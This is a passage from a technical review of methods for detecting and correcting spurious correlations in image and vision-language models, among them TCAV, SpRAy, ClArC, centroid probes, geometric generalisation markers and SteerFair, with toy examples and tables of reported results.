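They also measured how close the concepts are to perpendicular. The average cosine similarity between directions of different concepts was at most 0.026 for gender and race and 0.024 for dog breed and background. For clothing it was 0.231, so the guarantee for perpendicular concepts is less relevant there. Average face embeddings are unlikely to be as close to perpendicular as 0.026 because all faces have features in common, so that figure probably describes directions from which the shared content had already been removed.

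Debiasing can make searches less accurate even when it keeps other biases stable. Gerych and colleagues report that WRING maintained accuracy in searches for tops and bottoms among the clothing photographs, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. But in the model trained on LAION-2B, removing colour with image-based WRING lowered accuracy for tops from 81.3% to 63.2%, while projection lowered it to 77.1%.

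In a final test, they classified hair colour on CelebA after removing gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy for groups formed by gender and by three attributes they had not targeted.

| Attribute | No edit | Projection | WRING | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.8% | 78.9% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Age | 87.4% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Skin tone | 86.4% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
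| Nose shape | 85.9% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 84.2% |

FairerCLIP helped most with gender, but it requires labels and training and lost the most accuracy on the other attributes. WRING did better than projection on gender, age and nose shape. Projection did slightly better on skin tone, where the accuracy gap grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and to 8.9 with WRING. In MIT EECS's *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, Gerych says that with projection "you inadvertently squish everything around". WRING reduces that effect in most of these tests, but its accuracy on each untargeted attribute is within one point of projection's, and the comparison includes no margins of error.

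## Finding spurious correlations from the geometry

Removing an attribute such as the background from CLIP is worthwhile only if CLIP's predictions depend on it and shouldn't. A probe can't establish that, so one also has to look at how the model's later layers use the embeddings.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues base their TCAV test on the gradient of a class score. Let a be the activations that an input x produces in one layer, and let h(a) be the score that the remaining layers give to a class such as "zebra". The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast this score rises with each activation. Its dot product with the concept activation vector (CAV) v,

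S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

is the directional derivative of the class score along v. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's own images for which S(x) is positive. A meaningless direction should give 0.5 on average, so Kim and colleagues apply a t-test to the scores from their retrained CAVs to check whether the mean differs from 0.5.

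In the four-group example, 80% of waterbirds have a water background. The table compares four classifiers that predict "waterbird" when their score is positive. Both TCAV scores are for the background concept and are computed over the waterbirds. The first TCAV score uses the true background direction, (0, 1), and the second uses the tilted difference between group means, (1.2, 2).

| Classifier's score | TCAV score along (0, 1) | TCAV score along (1.2, 2) | Accuracy in the rare groups |
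|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| x1 + 0.5·max(0, x2) | 0.8 | 1 | 100% |
| x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

For the second classifier, the gradient is (1, 0.5) on water and (1, 0) on land, so S is 0.5 for the waterbirds on water and zero for the rest. The last two classifiers both have a TCAV score of 1, but one classifies every bird correctly and the other misclassifies every bird on an unusual background. The TCAV score depends on the sign of S and not its size, so it doesn't distinguish a slight dependence from a harmful one. With the tilted direction, even the classifier that doesn't use the background has a score of 1, because that direction points partly along the bird direction.

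### Checking TCAV against a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote a caption into each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others they replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks on these sets and tested them on images without captions, where a network that had relied on captions should do badly.

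For cabs, the networks stayed accurate without captions, and TCAV scores were higher for the image than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the image. Saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel matters to a prediction, were much less informative. Fifty crowd workers shown these maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

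TCAV also linked "female" to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, and ping-pong balls to a particular race. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, it gave a relatively high score for a type of aneurysm at the mild grade, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. This is consistent with the model's errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. There was no comparable check for the aprons, which would require equal numbers of pictures of men and women wearing aprons to test whether the network recognises aprons less often on men.

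### Scores that depend on the noise

The choice of CAV can determine the TCAV score. In the earlier example with lopsided noise, a property moves embeddings by (1, 0). Suppose that a model's output is the second coordinate, so the true sensitivity to the property is zero. The classifier-based CAV points along (0.51, −0.5), which gives a sensitivity of −0.5 for every input and a TCAV score of 0. An analyst would conclude that the property consistently lowers the output. If the noise ran along the other diagonal, the CAV would point along (0.51, 0.5) and the TCAV score would be 1, even though the model and the property are the same. The t-test does not detect this error, because the CAV tilts the same way in every run.

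In a similar experiment, Pahde and colleagues rotated the noise through 180 degrees. The sensitivity along the classifier-based CAV changed with the angle, while the sensitivity along their pattern-based CAV, the difference between group means, stayed at zero. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of synthetic birds. A single part, such as the wings, defined each class and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. With pattern-based CAVs, the TCAV scores for these parts were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. Classifier-based CAVs matched this in only one network. For some birds, noise in the classifier-based CAV outweighed the response to the wings and made the total negative. Distance from 0.5 is a lenient measure because a score of 0 for the defining part counts as being as good as a score of 1.

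Even with an accurate CAV, the score is unstable for concepts with little or no influence. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a practitioner may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and if the true sensitivity is zero, more examples don't help. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace the sign with

Φ(αS(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0.1 and −0.1 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. Under a Gaussian model, Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for α. One reproduces the average TCAV score over many CAVs using a single CAV, with no more variance. The other turns the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Neither can correct a tilted direction.

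### Erasing concepts to test a prediction

A prediction's positive sensitivity to a concept doesn't show that the prediction would change without it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by erasing concepts from an image's embedding and rerunning the rest of the network. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

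This test distinguishes the last two classifiers in the table only on pictures where the bird and background don't match. For a waterbird on water, both classifiers predict "waterbird" from the bird alone or the background alone. For a waterbird on land, the classifier x1 + 2·x2 gives −1 and predicts "landbird". Erasing the background raises its score to 1 and corrects the mistake. The classifier x1 + 0.5·x2 gets this picture right with or without the background.

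On real photographs, Canizales and colleagues found that the concept "harbour" alone was enough for a network to recognise some ships, and "forest" was enough for some deer. These look like shortcuts, although the concept directions come from CLIP's text encoder, and the "harbour" direction may partly encode "ship" because descriptions of harbours tend to mention ships. The researchers also acknowledge that erasing one concept can change others. Testing the network on photographs of harbours without ships would show more directly whether it relies on the harbour to recognise a ship.

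### Clustering explanation maps

Both TCAV and erasure require somebody to name the concept. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) can reveal artifacts that nobody has thought of, by grouping images that a network appears to classify for similar reasons. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended an earlier version to handle ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies the procedure to each class.

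1. Compute an explanation map for every image. Anders and colleagues start from the class score and divide it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, down to the pixels, keeping the total constant.
2. Measure how similar the maps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links as new coordinates, in which closely linked maps lie together, and divide the maps into clusters.
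4. Compute a separability score τ, which is high when the clusters are far apart relative to their spread.
5. Look at the most isolated clusters in the classes with the highest τ.

Looking for unusual activations is simpler but can miss this kind of artifact. Anders and colleagues added a small patch to a quarter of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and ranked the airplanes by how far their activations lay from the average along the direction of greatest variance. This ranking identified the patched images no better than chance. When they instead put the patch on images from other classes and relabelled those as airplanes, the same method identified them perfectly. Patched airplanes still look like airplanes, so they don't stand out from the rest of the class as relabelled images of other objects do.

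They then tested SpRAy on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of its training images, left everything else white, and trained a network. They then coloured every validation image to see whether the network had learned colour as a shortcut. Six digits had a high τ, and for five of these the network's accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The sixth, the digit 1, was closer to a false alarm, because colour affected that network comparatively little. SpRAy also missed the digit 8, whose network often misclassified coloured digits as 8s but had a τ close to zero.

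On ImageNet, SpRAy turned up several artifacts in a standard image network:

- a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks
- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles
- Chinese characters across pictures of cartons
- a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes
- dozens of near-identical renderings of one laptop.

The suspicious cluster can rank below the most isolated one. For swimming trunks, the two most isolated clusters were ordinary pictures of trunks, and the third consisted of men's bare upper bodies. The swimming trunks class separated best in a middle layer of the network, while the laptops and mountain bikes separated best at the pixel level.

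Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, τ was a strong indicator of suspected artifacts. In the other two groups it was nearly useless, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained artifacts, so a low τ doesn't rule them out.

Testing a suspicious cluster still requires an intervention, which is easy with artifacts like watermarks because one can paste them into other images. When Anders and colleagues added the garbage-truck watermark to every validation image, accuracy barely changed, even though the explanation maps had highlighted the watermark. Adding the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy drop sharply.

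### Centroids instead of activations

Walker and colleagues propose probing a different quantity, the centroid. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear formula, plus a constant, within each region. For any part of the network, they define the centroid of an input as the sum of the gradients of that part's outputs with respect to its input. The centroid summarises the formula for that input. Their linear centroids hypothesis is that the features a network uses are directions among its centroids rather than among its activations.

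The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They gave each picture one of ten colours, varied how strongly colour correlated with clothing type, and trained five networks at each level of correlation. A linear probe could read the colour from the networks' activations even when colour was random and therefore useless for the task. The probe could read colour from the centroids only to the extent that it correlated with clothing type.

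Walker and colleagues call a feature spurious if a network represents it but doesn't use it. By this definition, a colour that perfectly predicts the label isn't spurious, even though people looking for spurious correlations would want to find that kind of shortcut. The experiment also measures relevance by correlation in the training data. Changing the colours of test pictures would show directly whether each network's predictions depended on colour.

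In the four-group example, the classifier x1 has the centroid (1, 0) for every picture, so a probe on the centroids correctly finds no dependence on the background. The classifier x1 + 0.5·max(0, x2) has the centroid (1, 0.5) on water and (1, 0) on land, so the probe can detect the background. But the classifier x1 + 2·x2 has the centroid (1, 2) everywhere, so the probe finds nothing, even though this classifier depends on the background the most. Centroids reveal a feature that changes which formula the classifier applies, but not one that enters the same formula for every input. Deep networks with thousands of ReLUs are rarely this simple, but a negative result still can't prove that a network ignores a feature.

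In one case, centroids agreed with an intervention. Earlier researchers had swapped activations in the language model GPT-2 Large, one neuron at a time, and found a neuron responsible for predicting "an". Walker and colleagues measured how much each neuron in the same layer changed the centroid on a prompt where "an" comes next, and the "an" neuron ranked in the top 0.2%. They report that computing centroids takes only 10 to 15% longer than extracting activations.

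### Predicting failure on new data

Geometry might also give a general warning that a model will fail on new data, without identifying the feature at fault. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measure the cloud of embeddings that each class forms just before a network's final layer. They derive their measures from a thought experiment in which one projects the clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The number of dimensions at which P classes still have an even chance of being linearly separable is

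N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

Here D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and Ψ is the utility. Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for telling the classes apart. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11, and halving D would halve N. Low-dimensional clouds therefore make the familiar classes easier to separate.

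Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the classes of other datasets. Networks with a lower D and Ψ on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes, and both measures predicted this better than test accuracy did. The researchers suggest that such networks rely on a small set of features specialised for the original classes, which would fit shortcut learning.

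They also applied the measures to 20 public network designs, each available with older weights and newer ones that were more accurate on ImageNet. When D and Ψ favoured the same set of weights, they correctly predicted which would do better on another dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though that figure apparently covers all 20 designs.

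The geometry's advantage is smaller than this suggests. The measures favoured the older weights for all but one of the designs, and the published results imply that always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The comparisons also aren't independent, since each design appears nine times, once per dataset. For the largest vision transformer, the prediction was right on only one of the nine datasets.

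The measures also stopped working when the classes stayed the same and only the images changed. On noisy or pixelated versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A waterbird on land is likewise a familiar class in an unfamiliar picture, so D and Ψ may not predict worst-group accuracy. Testing this would require networks with known accuracy in the rare groups. Showing that compression causes the failures would require changing the compression during training and checking whether performance on new data also changes. Chou and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

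### What geometry leaves open

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that spurious correlations "may not be evident through geometric analysis alone", mainly because the same internal pattern can have several explanations. Suppose a system translates English into Spanish, which forces it to choose a gender for "doctor", and that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the output masculine could represent "doctor", in which case the system is biased, or "male", in which case it isn't. Both explanations fit the training data, and a network with too few dimensions may even have merged the two properties into one direction. Only new sentences, about a female doctor or a man with another job, can show which explanation is right.

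Geometric measures have the same problem. Lee and colleagues point out that a loss of dimensions and a shift in where the embeddings lie can both accompany the same failure. They want researchers to choose one quantity in advance, such as the angle between two concepts, and use it to predict which inputs the model will get wrong. For example, an overlap between the directions for profession and gender suggests which test sentences to write before anyone has noticed a bias.

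The argument is persuasive for measurements of embeddings alone, since all four classifiers in the table use identical embeddings. It is weaker against methods that include gradients, which can detect some kinds of use. But even knowing exactly what a network uses wouldn't show which uses are illegitimate. The cutting pattern that made accuracy collapse is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and for many of those images it was the only sign of the class. Anders and colleagues therefore leave the final decision about each artifact to human judgement.

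The best test depends on the attribute. One can paste a watermark into any picture or change a garment's colour, then compare the model's predictions on otherwise identical images. Gender or a natural background is harder to change without altering something else, so it is usually safer to collect examples in which the correlation fails. A few pictures of waterbirds on land would distinguish the last two classifiers in the table, which their TCAV scores can't do.

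## Correcting a trained model that relies on a spurious feature

If tests show that a network recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, one remedy is to delete the misleading images and train a new network. But this discards what a network could learn about waterbirds from those images, and retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced alongside their extension of SpRAy, corrects the existing network instead. It computes a direction for the artifact, in this case the water background, then either suppresses that direction whenever the network runs or uses it in fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further.

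### Class artifact compensation

ClArC has five steps.

1. Sort images of one class into those with the artifact and those without it, by hand or with SpRAy's clusters.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Compute a concept activation vector v from the two sets and scale it to length 1.
4. Choose a reference point z, which is the mean activation of one of the sets.
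5. After that layer, replace each activation vector a with

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

The first two terms are an orthogonal projection. The last term gives every image the same component along v as the reference point.

Computing the direction from a single class keeps it from also encoding class differences. In the four-group example, a background direction computed from waterbirds alone doesn't encode bird type.

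The projective version, P-ClArC, takes z from the images without the artifact and applies h to every input when the network runs, without changing any weights. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, takes z from the images with the artifact, applies h to a random share of the training images in every class, and fine-tunes the later layers. The artifact then no longer indicates the class. For instance, if 75% of the landbirds on land received a water background, 80% of both kinds of bird would appear on water. For a watermark, one can paste the mark into the images instead of using the vector.

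The result of P-ClArC depends on its reference point. For example, the classifier x1 + 2·x2 misclassifies both rare groups. If water is treated as the artifact, the reference is waterbirds on land, which lie at (1, −1), so P-ClArC sets x2 to −1 everywhere. Waterbirds then score −1 and landbirds −3, and the classifier calls every picture a landbird. Setting x2 to 0 instead gives waterbirds a score of 1 and landbirds −1, so every picture is classified correctly. Anders and colleagues designed P-ClArC for artifacts that occur in only one class, where the network already classifies images without the artifact correctly. If the artifact occurs in several classes, the later layers may need fine-tuning after the projection.

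### Tests on digits and ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first applied A-ClArC to networks trained on the coloured digits from their SpRAy test. Before the correction, the networks were about 99% accurate on test images with the same share of coloured digits as the training set. When every test image was coloured, some networks fell to 10% because they gave the same answer for every image. After A-ClArC, accuracy on fully coloured test sets was also close to 99%.

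Corrections are harder to evaluate on ImageNet because its artifacts help the network classify ordinary validation images, so a successful correction can lower accuracy on them. Anders and colleagues therefore added each artifact to all the validation images. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of the network without the correction, also for ten passes through the training data.

On images with artifacts pasted in, A-ClArC clearly beat the control for the Chinese characters on cartons and the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, where it brought accuracy back to about 50%. It helped slightly with mannequin heads and at most very slightly with the garbage-truck watermark, which had hardly affected the network before correction. Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly fall.

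A-ClArC also beat the control on all four artifacts represented by a CAV, but this test was easier. The test simulated the artifact by adding the same CAV that the network had just learned to ignore, so the result shows that the network is insensitive to that vector, whatever that vector represents. Explanation maps put less weight on the jigsaw pieces, a border around mountain bikes and the mannequin heads after the correction than before, but the correction failed to remove a coloured pattern on ocarinas.

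The same caution applies to P-ClArC's results. Adding the mannequin-head vector to one layer lowered the average normalised score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11, which is expected because its projection removes exactly what the test added. Its effect on unaltered images is more informative: their average scores changed by no more than 0.03.

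The examples limit how well the correction works. In one failure, all the stole pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. P-ClArC reduced the weight on the corners in an early layer, but in a later layer it mainly reduced the weight on the stole itself, and the weight on the corners increased.

### Corrections with pattern-based directions

RR-ClArC, a later version named after "right reasons", fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty on its sensitivity to the artifact:

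loss = classification loss + λ(∇f(a)·v)²

f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier's score is x1 + c·x2 and v points along the background axis, the penalty is λc², so training reduces c.

Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to test whether a pattern-based CAV, which is the difference between group means, gives a better correction than the normal to a classifier's decision boundary. They corrected networks for two artifacts they had added themselves, timestamps on skin-lesion photographs and extra brightness in X-rays, and for real band-aids in the lesion photographs. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the artifact and on test images without it.

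| Network and artifact | With artifact, no penalty | With artifact, SVM direction | With artifact, pattern direction | Without artifact, no penalty | Without artifact, pattern direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 36% | 69% | 82% | 80% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% | 76% | 75% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% | 84% | 76% |
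| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 74% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 79% | 79% | 79% | 84% | 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 82% | 82% | 79% | 87% | 84% |

The pattern-based direction did better than the SVM's in five of the six tests with artificial artifacts, most clearly for timestamps in VGG16. It did worse for brightness in ResNet18, possibly because other useful signals correlate with brightness there. Correcting with the pattern-based direction also reduced accuracy on clean images in some cases, by eight points for timestamps in ResNet18.

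For band-aids, the choice of direction made no difference to ResNet18, and the pattern-based direction made EfficientNet-B0 slightly worse. Adding band-aids lowered the accuracy of these two networks by only about five points, so there was little to correct. The test images were also imperfect because an automatic procedure cut out band-aids and pasted them into other pictures.

In VGG16, the pattern-based correction reduced the band-aid's share of the explanation map from 51% to 31%, while correcting with the SVM's direction reduced it to 46%. A smaller share doesn't show that predictions improved, because a map can highlight a feature that barely affects accuracy, like the garbage-truck watermark.

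### Five methods with very few counterexamples

These experiments started from artifacts that researchers had chosen or already identified and had enough data to compare corrections reliably. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and three other methods under harsher conditions.

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the network has learned to detect the bird but gives too much weight to the background.
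- Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates a slightly altered version of each image that changes the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

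The methods differ in how much labelling and computation they require.

| Method | Labels needed besides the task label | Training in the study |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Attribute labels for a balanced set, here 32 images (372 for one dataset) | Usually a few epochs |
| Group DRO | Attribute labels for every training and validation image | Often several hundred epochs, sometimes over 1,000 |
| P-ClArC | Attribute labels for a representative sample | At most 25 epochs, typically one to two minutes |
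| RR-ClArC | The same as P-ClArC | Sometimes over 200 epochs, each 10 to 100% slower than usual |
| CFKD | No attribute labels, but a judgement on four generated images per original | Up to 20 epochs after training an image generator and creating the altered images |

In this study, every method except CFKD was also tuned using attribute labels in the validation set. Assembling a balanced set of 32 images can require labeling far more than 32, because some of the images needed are rare.

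Delzer and Bender used five datasets. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the attribute is the brightness of the background. One CelebA task pairs smiling with the opacity of an added watermark, and another pairs blond hair with gender. Camelyon17 pairs cancer in tissue samples with the hospital that supplied them, which affects the samples' colour. Follicles pairs the maturity of ovarian follicles with their size.

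Every dataset except Follicles has two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual attribute value, which leaves two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, the attribute is evenly split in one class, which leaves a single rare group. In both versions, each rare group has 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images in total and a milder, naturally occurring correlation.

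The next table shows worst-group accuracy on test images when the methods had the true attribute labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
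| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
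| Average | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 35.8% |

CFKD and RR-ClArC did best on average, well ahead of P-ClArC and Group DRO. Delzer and Bender judged the methods mainly by mean accuracy over the four groups, and CFKD came first on this measure in six of the nine cases. On worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three.

Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had help from a teacher network trained on a version of the data with balanced groups. A human expert could replace the teacher, but would have to judge about 4,000 generated images for most of these datasets. Delzer and Bender both coauthored earlier work on CFKD, so this isn't a fully independent test of it.

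### What failed to reproduce

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer, had matched Group DRO in earlier work, but it barely improved some networks in Delzer and Bender's comparison. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 reused images correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, the network initially classified only 81.6% of the 372 reused images correctly, and DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against reusing memorised images than against last-layer retraining in general.

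Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. It normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that already fit nearly all of its training data. The earlier experiments in which group DRO succeeded also had hundreds of training images in the rare groups.

Choosing settings was a problem for every method that relied on the validation set. With two validation images in a rare group, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a large search will find settings that classify both images correctly by luck. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric Blond data, tuning on the validation set selected a projection after the first layer, although the sixth gave the best test results. Even on Follicles, where the rare groups had more than two validation images each, it selected an SVM-based direction that led to a mean group accuracy of 76.6%, while a pattern-based direction with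 otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%.

RR-ClArC was the most sensitive to its settings, and values that worked for one version of a dataset could fail on the other. Its results also became erratic when Delzer and Bender replaced the true attribute labels with labels from SpRAy. Worst-group accuracy on Follicles fell from 66.7% to 45.8%, below the uncorrected network's 48.1%. On symmetric Squares it rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, even though the SpRAy labels were almost identical to the true ones. A difference of 20 points can therefore arise largely by chance, so many of the gaps between methods in the table are hard to interpret.

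SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine cases, and in most of those the researchers first had to draw the clusters by hand. In the Blond data it tended to group pictures by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17 it picked out a few images with a black bar across them.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and this failure remains unexplained. Delzer and Bender thought the generated tissue images looked plausible but lacked the expertise to judge whether the changes made medical sense.

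### SteerFair

Attribute labels are unnecessary if a simple rule can describe the shortcut. For example, some language models that answer multiple-choice questions favour an option because of its position. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SteerFair, a method for such cases that creates its own examples of the bias.

1. List the rules that the model might follow, such as "choose the first option" and "choose the last option".
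2. Attach to each unlabelled question the answer that a rule gives, whether or not it is correct. If a question ends with "answer yes or no", the first-option rule gives "yes". If it ends with "answer no or yes", the same rule gives "no".
3. Run these examples through the model and record the outputs of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, at the last token.
4. For each rule and head, compute the first principal component of the outputs. Convert the components for the different rules into perpendicular unit vectors and average them to get a single vector u.
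5. When the model answers new questions, subtract αu from the head's output and rescale the result to its original length. The number α sets the strength of the edit.

The direction u may not represent a preference for a position. Standard software subtracts the average first, as in the word-pair example, so the first component may describe how the examples of a rule differ, perhaps in whether the attached answer is "yes" or "no". The evidence for SteerFair therefore has to come from its effect on answers.

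Adila and colleagues tested it on three models that answer questions about images. They used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and VGR, a set of yes-or-no questions about relations between objects. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across option orders or positions of the correct answer. ITI is a steering method that learns from labelled answers.

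| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SteerFair | Spread before | Spread after SteerFair | Spread after ITI, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, LLaVA | 64.3% | 65.5% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| ScienceQA, IDEFICS | 59.0% | 58.7% | 18.1 | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| ScienceQA, InstructBLIP | 56.3% | 56.9% | 21.3 | 9.2 | 25.9 |
| VGR, LLaVA | 71.0% | 71.5% | 12.6 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| VGR, IDEFICS | 52.6% | 52.1% | 15.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
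| VGR, InstructBLIP | 51.4% | 50.3% | 24.2 | 0.6 | 17.2 |

SteerFair reduced the spread in all six cases and hardly changed average accuracy. With 100 labels, ITI left a spread about 11 points larger on average than SteerFair's. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, however. After the edit, the order barely affected InstructBLIP's accuracy on VGR, but that accuracy was 50.3%, no better than guessing.

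Directions computed from one set of yes-or-no questions also generally reduced the spread on another, as one would expect if the bias depends on the order of the options rather than the subject of the question. SteerFair helped less when questions had many options. Adila and colleagues suspect that the averaging step is the cause, and the arithmetic supports this. The average of m perpendicular unit vectors has a component of only 1/m along each, so the edit subtracts half of each direction when there are two rules but only a fifth when there are five.

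### Editing at inference or retraining

An edit at inference takes little compute and is easy to undo. Once P-ClArC or SteerFair has a direction, it adds only a few vector operations to each run, whereas some other corrections for option order must run the model on several orderings of every question. But finding a good layer for P-ClArC can require an extensive search. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the later layers after the projection, so their results don't show how well P-ClArC works without retraining.

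Projection and retraining also have different side effects. A projection applies to every input and every class, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be legitimate evidence for another. Water, for example, is a misleading clue for identifying a duck but a reasonable one for identifying a lake. RR-ClArC can restrict its penalty to chosen classes. Retraining can lower accuracy on groups that the network used to classify well. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO raised accuracy in the rare groups but lowered it in the common ones, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC largely avoided this drop.

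Whether a network can still use a spurious feature after an edit depends on which layers can still change. P-ClArC removes one direction at one layer, but nonlinear later layers may recover the attribute from what remains, as they can after LEACE. Fine-tuning those layers on data with the same correlation encourages this recovery. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because further training could make them encode the artifact in a different direction that the projection doesn't remove.

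RR-ClArC has a different loophole, because its penalty measures only how the output responds to small changes. A classifier that adds 2 to x1 when x2 is positive and subtracts 2 when x2 is negative still misclassifies both rare groups, but its penalty is zero because small changes to the background don't alter its score in any of the four groups. A network can approximate this classifier with a steep step between the two backgrounds. Anders and colleagues raise a related objection to penalties on explanation maps, since one can manipulate a network to produce almost any map without changing its predictions.

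SteerFair subtracts the same vector from every input, so the differences between inputs that encode the order of the options remain. It also edits only the last token, so later attention heads can still read the order from the tokens of the question. Editing heads in several layers makes this less likely to affect the answer but doesn't prevent it. A corrected model may still use the spurious feature in another way even if it has low sensitivity along the edited direction, so it also needs testing on new examples from the rare groups or, for SteerFair, on new questions with their options reordered.
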